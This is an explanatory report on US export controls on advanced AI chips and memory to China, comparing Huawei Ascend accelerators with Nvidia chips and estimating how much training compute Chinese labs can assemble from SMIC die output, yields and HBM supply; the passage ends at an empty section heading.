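# China's domestic AI chips and the training of frontier models under US export controls

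## What the export controls restrict and how to judge the way around them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It reviews most applications with a presumption of denial. In December 2024 it extended the requirement to the memory that such chips depend on. China is building its own supply. Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures them. Chinese developers also hold or rent large numbers of chips designed by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. It is disputed whether these combined supplies let Chinese laboratories keep training frontier models, meaning models that match or come close to the best of their time.

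A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter or publish the model. Training and inference consist almost entirely of arithmetic on decimal numbers, and one such operation is called a FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

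### How an accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a processor built for this arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, describes its parts in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. The arithmetic happens on a logic die, a piece of silicon that cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside it. The logic die and the HBM are mounted on an interposer, usually another slice of silicon, whose dense copper wiring carries data between them. The whole assembly is called the package. Because die size is limited, designers put several dies into one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two logic dies.

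High-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters because a logic die sits idle when it lacks data. Traditional memory delivers about 25 gigabytes per second and modern HBM about 3,350, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. HBM is also expensive. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

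Factories print logic dies on wafers of silicon. A lithography machine projects a pattern of ultraviolet light onto a light-sensitive coating, etching machines cut the pattern into the material below, and the factory repeats the cycle layer by layer. A finer pattern fits more transistors on a die. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (nm). *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the progress from 65 nm in 2005 to 3 nm in 2022.

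Chinese factories own deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older technology than extreme ultraviolet (EUV). EUV machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns in a single exposure. Their only commercial supplier is the Dutch company ASML, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories should in principle be unable to make 2 and 3 nm chips, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. They can still make 7 nm chips through multipatterning, which pushes a DUV machine past its normal resolution by splitting one dense pattern into several coarser ones and exposing them in turn. SMIC made the 7 nm processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of September 2023 this way, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had used the same method for its early 7 nm production. The extra exposures slow production,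 raise costs and create more chances for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm until at least the end of the decade.

### The controls from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls and issues export licenses. Much of the controls' reach depends on the foreign direct product rule, under which a product made abroad can fall under American export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The leading makers of advanced chips and memory all do. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The measures of those years mostly targeted named companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts, while later ones apply to all of China.

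The first of these was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October. It blocked the purchase of finished accelerators. A chip needed a licence if it passed both a performance score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992, just over the threshold. The H100, released in 2022, scores more than three times as much.

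The same rule also restricted the manufacture of substitutes in China. Exporters needed a licence for listed chipmaking machines, and for any item under US jurisdiction that they knew would go to a Chinese factory producing advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" meant nodes of about 14 to 16 nm and below. Americans needed a licence to service equipment in such factories, even if the equipment was not subject to US rules. The rule was more lenient towards foreign-owned factories in China if the owner had its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country. Bureau of Industry and Security officials would judge those applications case by case.

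Nvidia quickly found the gap in the chip thresholds and sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with a slower link between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the H800 for its language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is the performance score divided by die area. The density test covers small dies that are individually slow but as efficient as the best, and that a buyer could use in large numbers. The 2023 rules also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and more types of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, could do far less arithmetic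 but kept fast memory, which suited it to inference, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

Equipment was harder to police than chips. The Netherlands agreed in March 2023 to restrict ASML's more advanced DUV machines, and Japan aligned its rules. But most other tools can make both older and advanced chips, so controlling them depends on knowing which factory will use them. CSIS describes two SMIC factories, one for advanced chips and one for older ones, connected by a bridge with an automated track that carried wafers between them. In practice they were one factory, but only half of it was subject to the strict rules. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had bought American equipment through shell companies.

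Chinese chip designers kept access to memory longest. For more than two years after the first rule, they could not buy an H100 but could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in bulk, chiefly from Samsung. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market, and the rules of 2 December 2024 stopped all three from selling advanced HBM to China. The rules cover the Korean firms because they make their memory with American machines. The restrictions depend on the memory's bandwidth per unit of area. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, puts the start of the control at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, while CSIS gives 3.3 as the point where the countrywide ban begins. HBM2, a type from 2016, falls below the higher figure, and suppliers may still sell it to China on condition that it does not go into AI chips.

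The same package also made it harder for China to produce HBM itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool. They cover machines that make the vertical connections through an HBM stack, and others that help with multipatterning. Chinese stockpiling weakened the package for a while. Within a day of the announcement, ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* suggested that stockpiling might already have made the rules partly obsolete. Epoch AI estimates that the foreign HBM Chinese firms bought before the ban was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, but would not last beyond 2026.

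### The chain of estimates

Nobody publishes a figure for the computing power that Chinese laboratories can put into training. Analysts build it up from parts. They begin with the speed of one Chinese chip, usually as a fraction of an H100. They then count the logic dies that Chinese factories can turn out, which depends on the number of wafers, the dies on each wafer and the yield, the share of dies that work. They count the memory separately. Dies and memory meet in the package:

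*finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory ÷ memory per chip)*

Each accelerator needs both logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the scarcer of the two limits how many can be made. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked HBM. At two dies per chip, the dies would have been enough for up to 750,000 chips. If the estimate was right, SMIC could have doubled its output of dies without adding to the number of finished chips, and an analyst who misjudged SMIC's yield by half would still have got the total right.

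An error in estimating the scarce input causes a proportional error in the estimate of chip output. Epoch AI later put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, many of them built with foreign memory, which is roughly three to four times the SemiAnalysis figure. Total computing power is the number of chips times the speed of each, so gaps in the two multiply. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 volume at about a quarter of Nvidia's, in chips that are about seven times weaker on paper, which would give Huawei roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output of computing power. Errors also multiply, so overstating the memory supply, the packaging yield and the speed per chip by 30 per cent each gives 2.2 times the true figure.

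Foreign hardware adds to the computing power that Chinese firms get from domestic chips. It includes Nvidia chips that the firms bought legally or smuggled in, including any H200s sold under the licences that the Trump administration announced in December 2025. It also includes chips that they rent abroad, which are the subject of a November 2026 US rule on remote access. The larger the foreign part is, the less an error about domestic production affects the total. The foreign part was very large in 2024, when about a million Nvidia processors reached China legally, compared with some 200,000 Ascend 910Bs from Huawei, according to an earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

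A national total still has to become a training run, and a great deal disappears on the way:

*FLOP in a run = chips in the run × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations; most of the rest is lost waiting for data. Blablová and Rahman estimated that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei was aiming to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year. If one laboratory got a tenth of them, trained for three months and reached 30 per cent utilisation, it would have 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of the theoretical total. These assumptions are only illustrative, but Blablová and Rahman also doubted that the Ascends would suffice for leading models, because dozens of developers compete for the chips, inference takes many of them, and large Huawei clusters have had poor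 utilisation.

The last number in the chain is the number of frontier-weight producers, meaning organisations that can train a frontier model from scratch and so decide whether to make its weights public. It depends on how much compute a frontier run needs and how much one laboratory can gather. The same national stock of chips might support one producer or five, depending on how its owners divide it.

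### Far below the frontier, or only at a higher price

McGuire argues that the controls keep China far behind the frontier and that the gap is growing. Using Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, he calculates that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even on production figures he considered very aggressive, Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. His high estimate for 2025, 800,000 chips, matches Epoch AI's later estimate, so his argument does not depend on undercounting Huawei's production. Epoch AI's own figure for 2026 is under 4 per cent.

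The opposing view is that the controls only make Chinese models more expensive. A lab with weaker chips can use more of them, wait longer and pay for more electricity, and CSIS lists this brute-force approach among the things underestimated in the 2022 rule. Blablová and Rahman concluded that the hardware gap "doesn't prevent Chinese developers from training and running frontier AI models", though they expected the added cost to be a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went much further in 2025, saying that China was "right behind us". He was lobbying at the time for permission to sell to China, and Blablová and Rahman examined his claim and did not accept it.

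The two sides partly measure different things. McGuire's percentages compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Nvidia supplies customers worldwide for both training and inference, so even a small share of its output can be a lot of hardware. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. On paper, that is about three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest data centre in operation when McGuire wrote. But half of Huawei's chips that year are a version with slower memory, designed for one stage of inference, and no single laboratory will get all the rest.

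McGuire's argument grows stronger over time. According to the figure he uses, the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chip output nearly doubles between 2025 and 2026. If both rates continued, even a supply that was ample for one year's frontier model would be too small within a few years, unless foreign hardware filled the gap or Chinese developers learned to train equally good models with less computing power.

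## Comparing a Huawei Ascend chip with an Nvidia chip

Any estimate of China's computing power starts from the speed of one chip, and data sheets list different speeds for different number formats. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits respectively. With fewer bits, a chip calculates faster and a model takes up less memory, but the arithmetic is less precise. Developers train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats and use FP4 mainly for inference. Makers quote speeds in petaflops (PFLOPS), or 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

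The table compares four Ascend chips with Nvidia's H100, B300 (the strongest Blackwell chip) and Rubin, which follows Blackwell. The speeds are the makers' own peak ratings. The Ascend speeds come from Tom's Hardware's table of Huawei's roadmap, from Epoch AI and, for the 910C's arithmetic speed, from TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 910B has a range because Huawei sold several versions. The table includes FP16 speeds only where they are needed for the conversion.

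| Chip | FP16 (PFLOPS) | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Volume shipments | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.3–0.4 | none | none | 64 | 1.6 | 2024 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | 2025 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | early 2026 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1 | 2 | 96 or 144 | 4 | late 2026 | 0.5 |
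| Nvidia H100 | 0.989 | 1.979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | – | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 2025 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | late 2026 | 8.8 |

### Converting to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's. For the 950DT:

*1 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.5 H100-equivalents*

The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so Epoch AI compares FP16 speeds instead:

*0.8 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 0.8 H100-equivalents*

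Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, now scores higher than its 2026 successor, the 950DT. Part of the drop is real, because Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400 and gave some of the remaining area to circuits that make the chip easier to program. It probably chose smaller dies because they are less likely to contain a defect. The rest of the drop comes from the change in number format. A laboratory that trains in FP16 gets about 0.8 of an H100's speed from a 910C. If it trains in FP8, it gets only 0.4, because the H100 doubles its speed and the 910C cannot. The 950DT is then a quarter faster than the 910C.

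Estimates of national totals in H100-equivalents depend on the conversion ratio chosen for each chip. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's 2026 production combines about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, counted as 0.5 of an H100 each, with 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, counted as 0.8 each. Counting the same 910Cs at 0.4 would lower the total by nearly a fifth, to about 715,000.

### Which number matters for which job

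Either arithmetic speed or the speed of reading data from memory can limit a chip, depending on the job. In FP8, each weight takes up one byte. For each token (a word or part of a word), the chip performs two operations with each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. A 950DT can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second but read only 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to apply each weight to about 125 tokens per read.

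Prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, easily passes that mark. The chip processes the whole prompt together, often thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Training also processes very many tokens at a time, so the best first measure of a chip for training is its arithmetic speed in the number format the laboratory uses. H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable unit for training, though memory size and the links between chips also matter.

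Memory bandwidth is a better measure than arithmetic speed for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip must read the weights again for each. Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights per token, stored in FP8. A 950DT can read them 80 times a second, which limits one user to 80 tokens per second. The limit would be about 32 on the 950PR, which has the same arithmetic speed as the 950DT, and 160 on a B300. Serving many users together raises total output because one reading of the weights serves them all, but the chip still has to read each user's stored conversation separately.

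The gap between the 950DT and the B300 depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | 950DT | B300 | B300's advantage | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75× | prefill in FP4 |
| FP8 arithmetic | 1 PFLOPS | 4.5 PFLOPS | 4.5× | training, prefill in FP8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2× | decode |
| FP4 arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4× | cost of prefill |
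| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none | cost of decode |

Epoch AI's figure of a 6.75-fold gap in FP4 overstates the difference for training in FP8, because Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, whereas Huawei's Ascend is only twice as fast.

The comparisons per dollar are the least reliable. Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent because components were scarce. If the 950DT cost $20,000 before the increase, it now costs $32,000. At that price, the B300's advantage in arithmetic per dollar grows to 5.4 times, and it offers 1.6 times the bandwidth per dollar, where the two chips had been tied. Chinese buyers also cannot simply order a B300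 at the list price.

How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's depends heavily on the measure. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That many chips equal about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 190,000 in memory bandwidth, which matters more for a service that spends much of its time generating answers.

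### Why Huawei split the 950 into two versions

The 950PR and the 950DT contain the same logic dies but different memory. Epoch AI attributes the difference to what Chinese suppliers could make. At the start of 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, produced far too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascends but plenty of LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. Huawei could use LPDDR in a chip sold for prefill, where slow memory reduces performance least, and keep the scarce HBM for a chip that needs it. The names fit this explanation, since PR stands for prefill and recommendation and DT stands for decode and training.

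Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own design and has given few production details, so the claim that the 950PR uses LPDDR is an inference, though the evidence for it is fairly good. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules sit further from the logic dies than HBM could. The 950PR also entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT's HBM output was still very small.

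A count of "Ascend 950s" is therefore too coarse for comparing training capacity, because it combines the 950PR and the 950DT. The two chips have the same peak speed, and a laboratory could train on the 950PR, but every step that moves a lot of data for little arithmetic would take two and a half times as long as on the 950DT.

### The roadmap after September 2026

Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled a single Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. In September 2026, at the company's annual conference, Huawei Connect, rotating chairman David Wang announced two versions, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, a Chinese account of the speech, adds that the 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, with computing power doubling in each yearly generation. The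 specifications below come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian trade report.

| Chip | Due | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 1.8 |
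| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 3.6 |

Epoch AI lists an Ascend 990 for 2030, the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking logic dies.

The new plan is better for inference than for training. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what Huawei had led people to expect. The 970's FP4 speed rose from 8 to 14 PFLOPS, while its FP8 speed fell from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS. For a laboratory training in FP8, the main benefit of the revision is getting the 960DT three quarters earlier.

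Can Huawei deliver the doublings? A chip gets faster if its maker prints denser transistors or puts more silicon into the package. Epoch AI expects the 950 and the 960 to share one SMIC process, so density contributes nothing to the first doubling. The 970 probably moves to a process about 20 per cent denser. If speed simply follows the number of transistors:

*growth in silicon = growth in speed ÷ growth in density*

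The 960DT doubles the 950DT's FP8 speed at the same density, so it needs twice the silicon, about 1,600 square millimetres instead of 800. The 970 is 1.8 times as fast as the 960DT and 1.2 times as dense, so it needs 1.5 times the silicon, or about 2,400 square millimetres. That is six dies of today's size, or three at close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. The 980 would need 1.7 to 2 times as much silicon as the 970, depending on whether SMIC has a denser process ready by then.

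Better design could reduce these numbers. Huawei, for example, doubled the 960PR's FP4 speed relative to the 960DT's without raising the FP8 speed. But the last generation shows little sign of similar gains in formats with more bits. If the 950 runs FP16 at half its FP8 speed, as the H100 does, it delivers about 0.6 TFLOPS per square millimetre of logic, the same as the 910C. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's plan for these years relies largely on packaging. Bigger packages hold more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its transistors are about twice as dense as Huawei's.

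### How far behind

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's individual chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and expects the gap to last until at least 2030. The Ascend 950DT of late 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022. The Ascend 970, which Epoch AI expected in late 2028, would be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the lag on Huawei's old roadmap. That estimate still holds for training, but under the new roadmap the lag varies even more with the measure used. At FP8, Huawei would not pass the B300 until the 980 in 2029, four years after Nvidia's chip reached the market. At FP4, it would do so with the 970 in 2028, a lag of three years. On memory bandwidth, the 960DT would overtake the B300 in early 2027, a lag of less than two years.

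Forecasts of a widening gap need more correction. McGuire's forecast of a seventeenfold gap in the second half of 2027 predates the new roadmap. Epoch AI also expected a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027, which is Rubin's speed divided by the 950's. The 960DT is now due early that year, and Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next step, has reportedly slipped to 2028. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast as a 960DT at both FP8 and FP4. That is still nearly double the B300's current lead at FP8, so Huawei is losing ground per chip, but the gap is about half what those forecasts implied.

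Huawei argues that customers buy whole systems rather than single chips, and that fast links between thousands of Ascends make up for the weakness of each one. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, agrees that "system-level competitiveness matters more than ever". Epoch AI also thinks Huawei competes best in large systems.

Good links between chips can raise utilisation, but not above 100 per cent. If a cluster of B300s trains in FP8 at 30 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 950DTs would need 135 per cent to do as much work per chip. Higher utilisation therefore cannot close the gap, and a Huawei system needs more chips to catch up. A laboratory with enough money and electricity can add them, but this helps China as a whole much less, because every extra chip comes out of the same yearly production. Epoch AI suspects that the gap is wider in practice than in the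 specifications, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more out of its hardware.

### Common errors

Nvidia also rates the H100 at 3.96 PFLOPS in FP8 "with sparsity", a feature that skips half the weights if the developer has set them to zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not use this feature, so dividing the 950DT's dense speed by the sparse figure understates the chip at 0.25 H100-equivalents, half the correct value.

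When Huawei launched the Atlas 350, a card with the Ascend 950PR chip, it claimed the card was 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). The Atlas figure is an FP4 speed, and the H20 has no FP4 hardware, so the comparison is between different number formats.

Counting dies as chips overstates the number of chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs for 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips. Nvidia has caused the same confusion. It first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, based on the number of dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, based on the number of packages.

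Nvidia advertises 1.8 TB/s of link bandwidth for a Blackwell chip, which is the total for both directions, or 0.9 TB/s each way. Huawei's figure of 2 TB/s for the Ascend 950 is probably also a two-way total, so halving only one of the two figures would make the comparison wrong by a factor of two.

Huawei's announced specifications and dates can differ from what it ships. Its roadmap gave the 950PR 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 128 GB of memory, but the Atlas 350, which uses the chip, offers 1.56 PFLOPS and at most 112 GB. If all 750,000 of the 950PRs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate ran that much below plan, Huawei's total computing power in the estimate would fall by a little under 10 per cent. Huawei did get the 950PR into mass production on schedule, but a chip that is "ready" in the first quarter of 2027 may take months to ship in quantity. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward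 again* that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand.

News reports can also attribute a real shipment to the wrong product. The opening summary of *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says that more than 1,000 systems built from the Ascend 950 are already in use. According to 杨's fuller account of the same speech, the thousand systems contain the older 910C, and Huawei gave no number for the 950.

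## Counting the logic dies China can make

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each of which needs two working logic dies. SMIC has to make these dies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses for its densest chips. SMIC doesn't publish its capacity for such dies or its yield, so analysts have to estimate both.

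### Printing fine patterns with coarse light

The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In one exposure they can print parallel lines no closer than about 76 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. A 7 nm process needs lines about 40 nm apart. (The names of process nodes no longer match any dimension on the chip.) SMIC prints these finer lines with multipatterning. It either exposes a layer through two or more masks (the plates that carry the pattern), or prints a coarse pattern once, coats the sides of the lines with a thin film and etches away the original lines, which leaves twice as many.

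Both methods make production slower and more expensive. A layer with three exposures occupies the lithography machine three times as long as a layer with one, and the wafer has to go through coating and etching again each time. The exposures also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and the small risk of ruining a die at each step adds up. If each of 30 extra steps ruined half a per cent of the dies, the factory would lose 14 per cent of them.

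SMIC's advanced processes are called N+2, N+3 and N+4. The table gives Epoch AI's density figures for all but N+2, which resembles TSMC's first 7 nm process and should have a similar density.

| Process | Transistors per mm² | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 90 million | processor of the Mate 60 Pro phone (2023) |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 million | Ascend 950 and 960 |
| SMIC N+4 (planned) | 137 million | probably Ascend 970 (2028) |
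| TSMC N3P | 224 million | Nvidia Rubin |

Whether N+3 counts as a 7 nm or a 5 nm process depends partly on labelling. According to Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, a teardown put Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor in the 7 nm class. The chip was denser than SMIC's earlier work but much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals. Epoch AI describes both N+3 and N+4 as equivalent to 5 to 7 nm. Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chips, over a third more than Epoch AI's figure for N+3. Huawei and Epoch AI probably count differently, so comparing densities from a single source is safer.

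At these densities, SMIC needs twice as much silicon as TSMC for the same number of transistors, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to hold through 2030. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm process by 2029, while SMIC moves to N+4 and then N+5.

### Yield and die size

A single defect in the wrong place can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. The usual estimate is:

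*working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield*

*yield = exp(−defect density × die area)*

The second formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, so a die of twice the area is like two small dies that must both be free of defects. If the small die yields 70 per cent, the large one yields 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that it yields 70 per cent. The implied defect density is:

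*−ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²*

The next table applies that density to larger dies on a standard 300 mm wafer, not counting incomplete dies at the edge.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

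Huawei seems to have shrunk the 950's dies to get more computing power from each wafer, even though each chip is slower. A wafer of 910C dies is enough for seven chips, and a wafer of 950 dies is enough for 25. Each 910C counts as 0.8 of an H100 and each 950 as 0.5, so the wafer of 910C dies provides about 6 H100-equivalents and the wafer of 950 dies about 13, more than twice as much.

The 70 per cent yield for the phone chip is an assumption, and the results are very sensitive to it. If the phone chip yields 60 per cent, the 950's die yields 22 per cent and the 910C's 8 per cent. If it yields 80 per cent, those figures rise to 52 and 34 per cent. The formula also tends to underestimate how many large dies are usable. Real defects cluster, which leaves more of the wafer clean, and a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower version. The comparison between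 large and small dies is more reliable than any single yield in the table.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC's total capacity for 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2025. They forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative.

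Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 430,000 Ascend 910Cs as well as the 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If one package in five fails, Huawei needs about 2.7 million of the smaller dies and 1.1 million of the larger ones. At the yields in the table, making them would take about 128,000 wafers a year, even if none of the dies came from a stockpile. That is about 10,700 wafers a month, less than a fifth of the 60,000 available. If the phone chip yields only 60 per cent, Huawei would need about 20,000 a month, or a third.

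Patel and colleagues also concluded that the Ascend line needs at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. They wrote that this would produce millions of dies per month, but they must have meant per year, since 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies even if every one works. They expected memory to replace SMIC as the limit on Ascend production by the end of 2025.

Huawei's accelerators have to share the factories with other chips. Ten million phone processors take up about 2,600 wafers a month at a 70 per cent yield, and Huawei sells phones in the tens of millions. Patel and colleagues noted that phone chips had been the better business for SMIC because small dies yield much better. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, still have their processors made at TSMC, which reduces demand for SMIC's capacity.

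Evidence from 2026 points to a shortage. In July 2026, Liang and Li called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). This is compatible with the SemiAnalysis estimate if SMIC serves Huawei first. SMIC could then have enough capacity for Huawei but far too little for the other designers, who also matter for the national total.

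SMIC's accounts are of limited use for counting AI logic dies because the figures cover all its factories, most of which make older kinds of chip. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter, that its revenue was 36 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that it told customers to expect higher prices. In the third quarter revenue rose again, to $3.19 billion. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that AI-related demand beat SMIC's forecast. But the examples that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun gave were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, not accelerators.

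The forecast of 60,000 wafers a month therefore remains unconfirmed, but analysts take further growth seriously. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer production and Huawei combines small dies in advanced packages.

### The delay between wafer and chip

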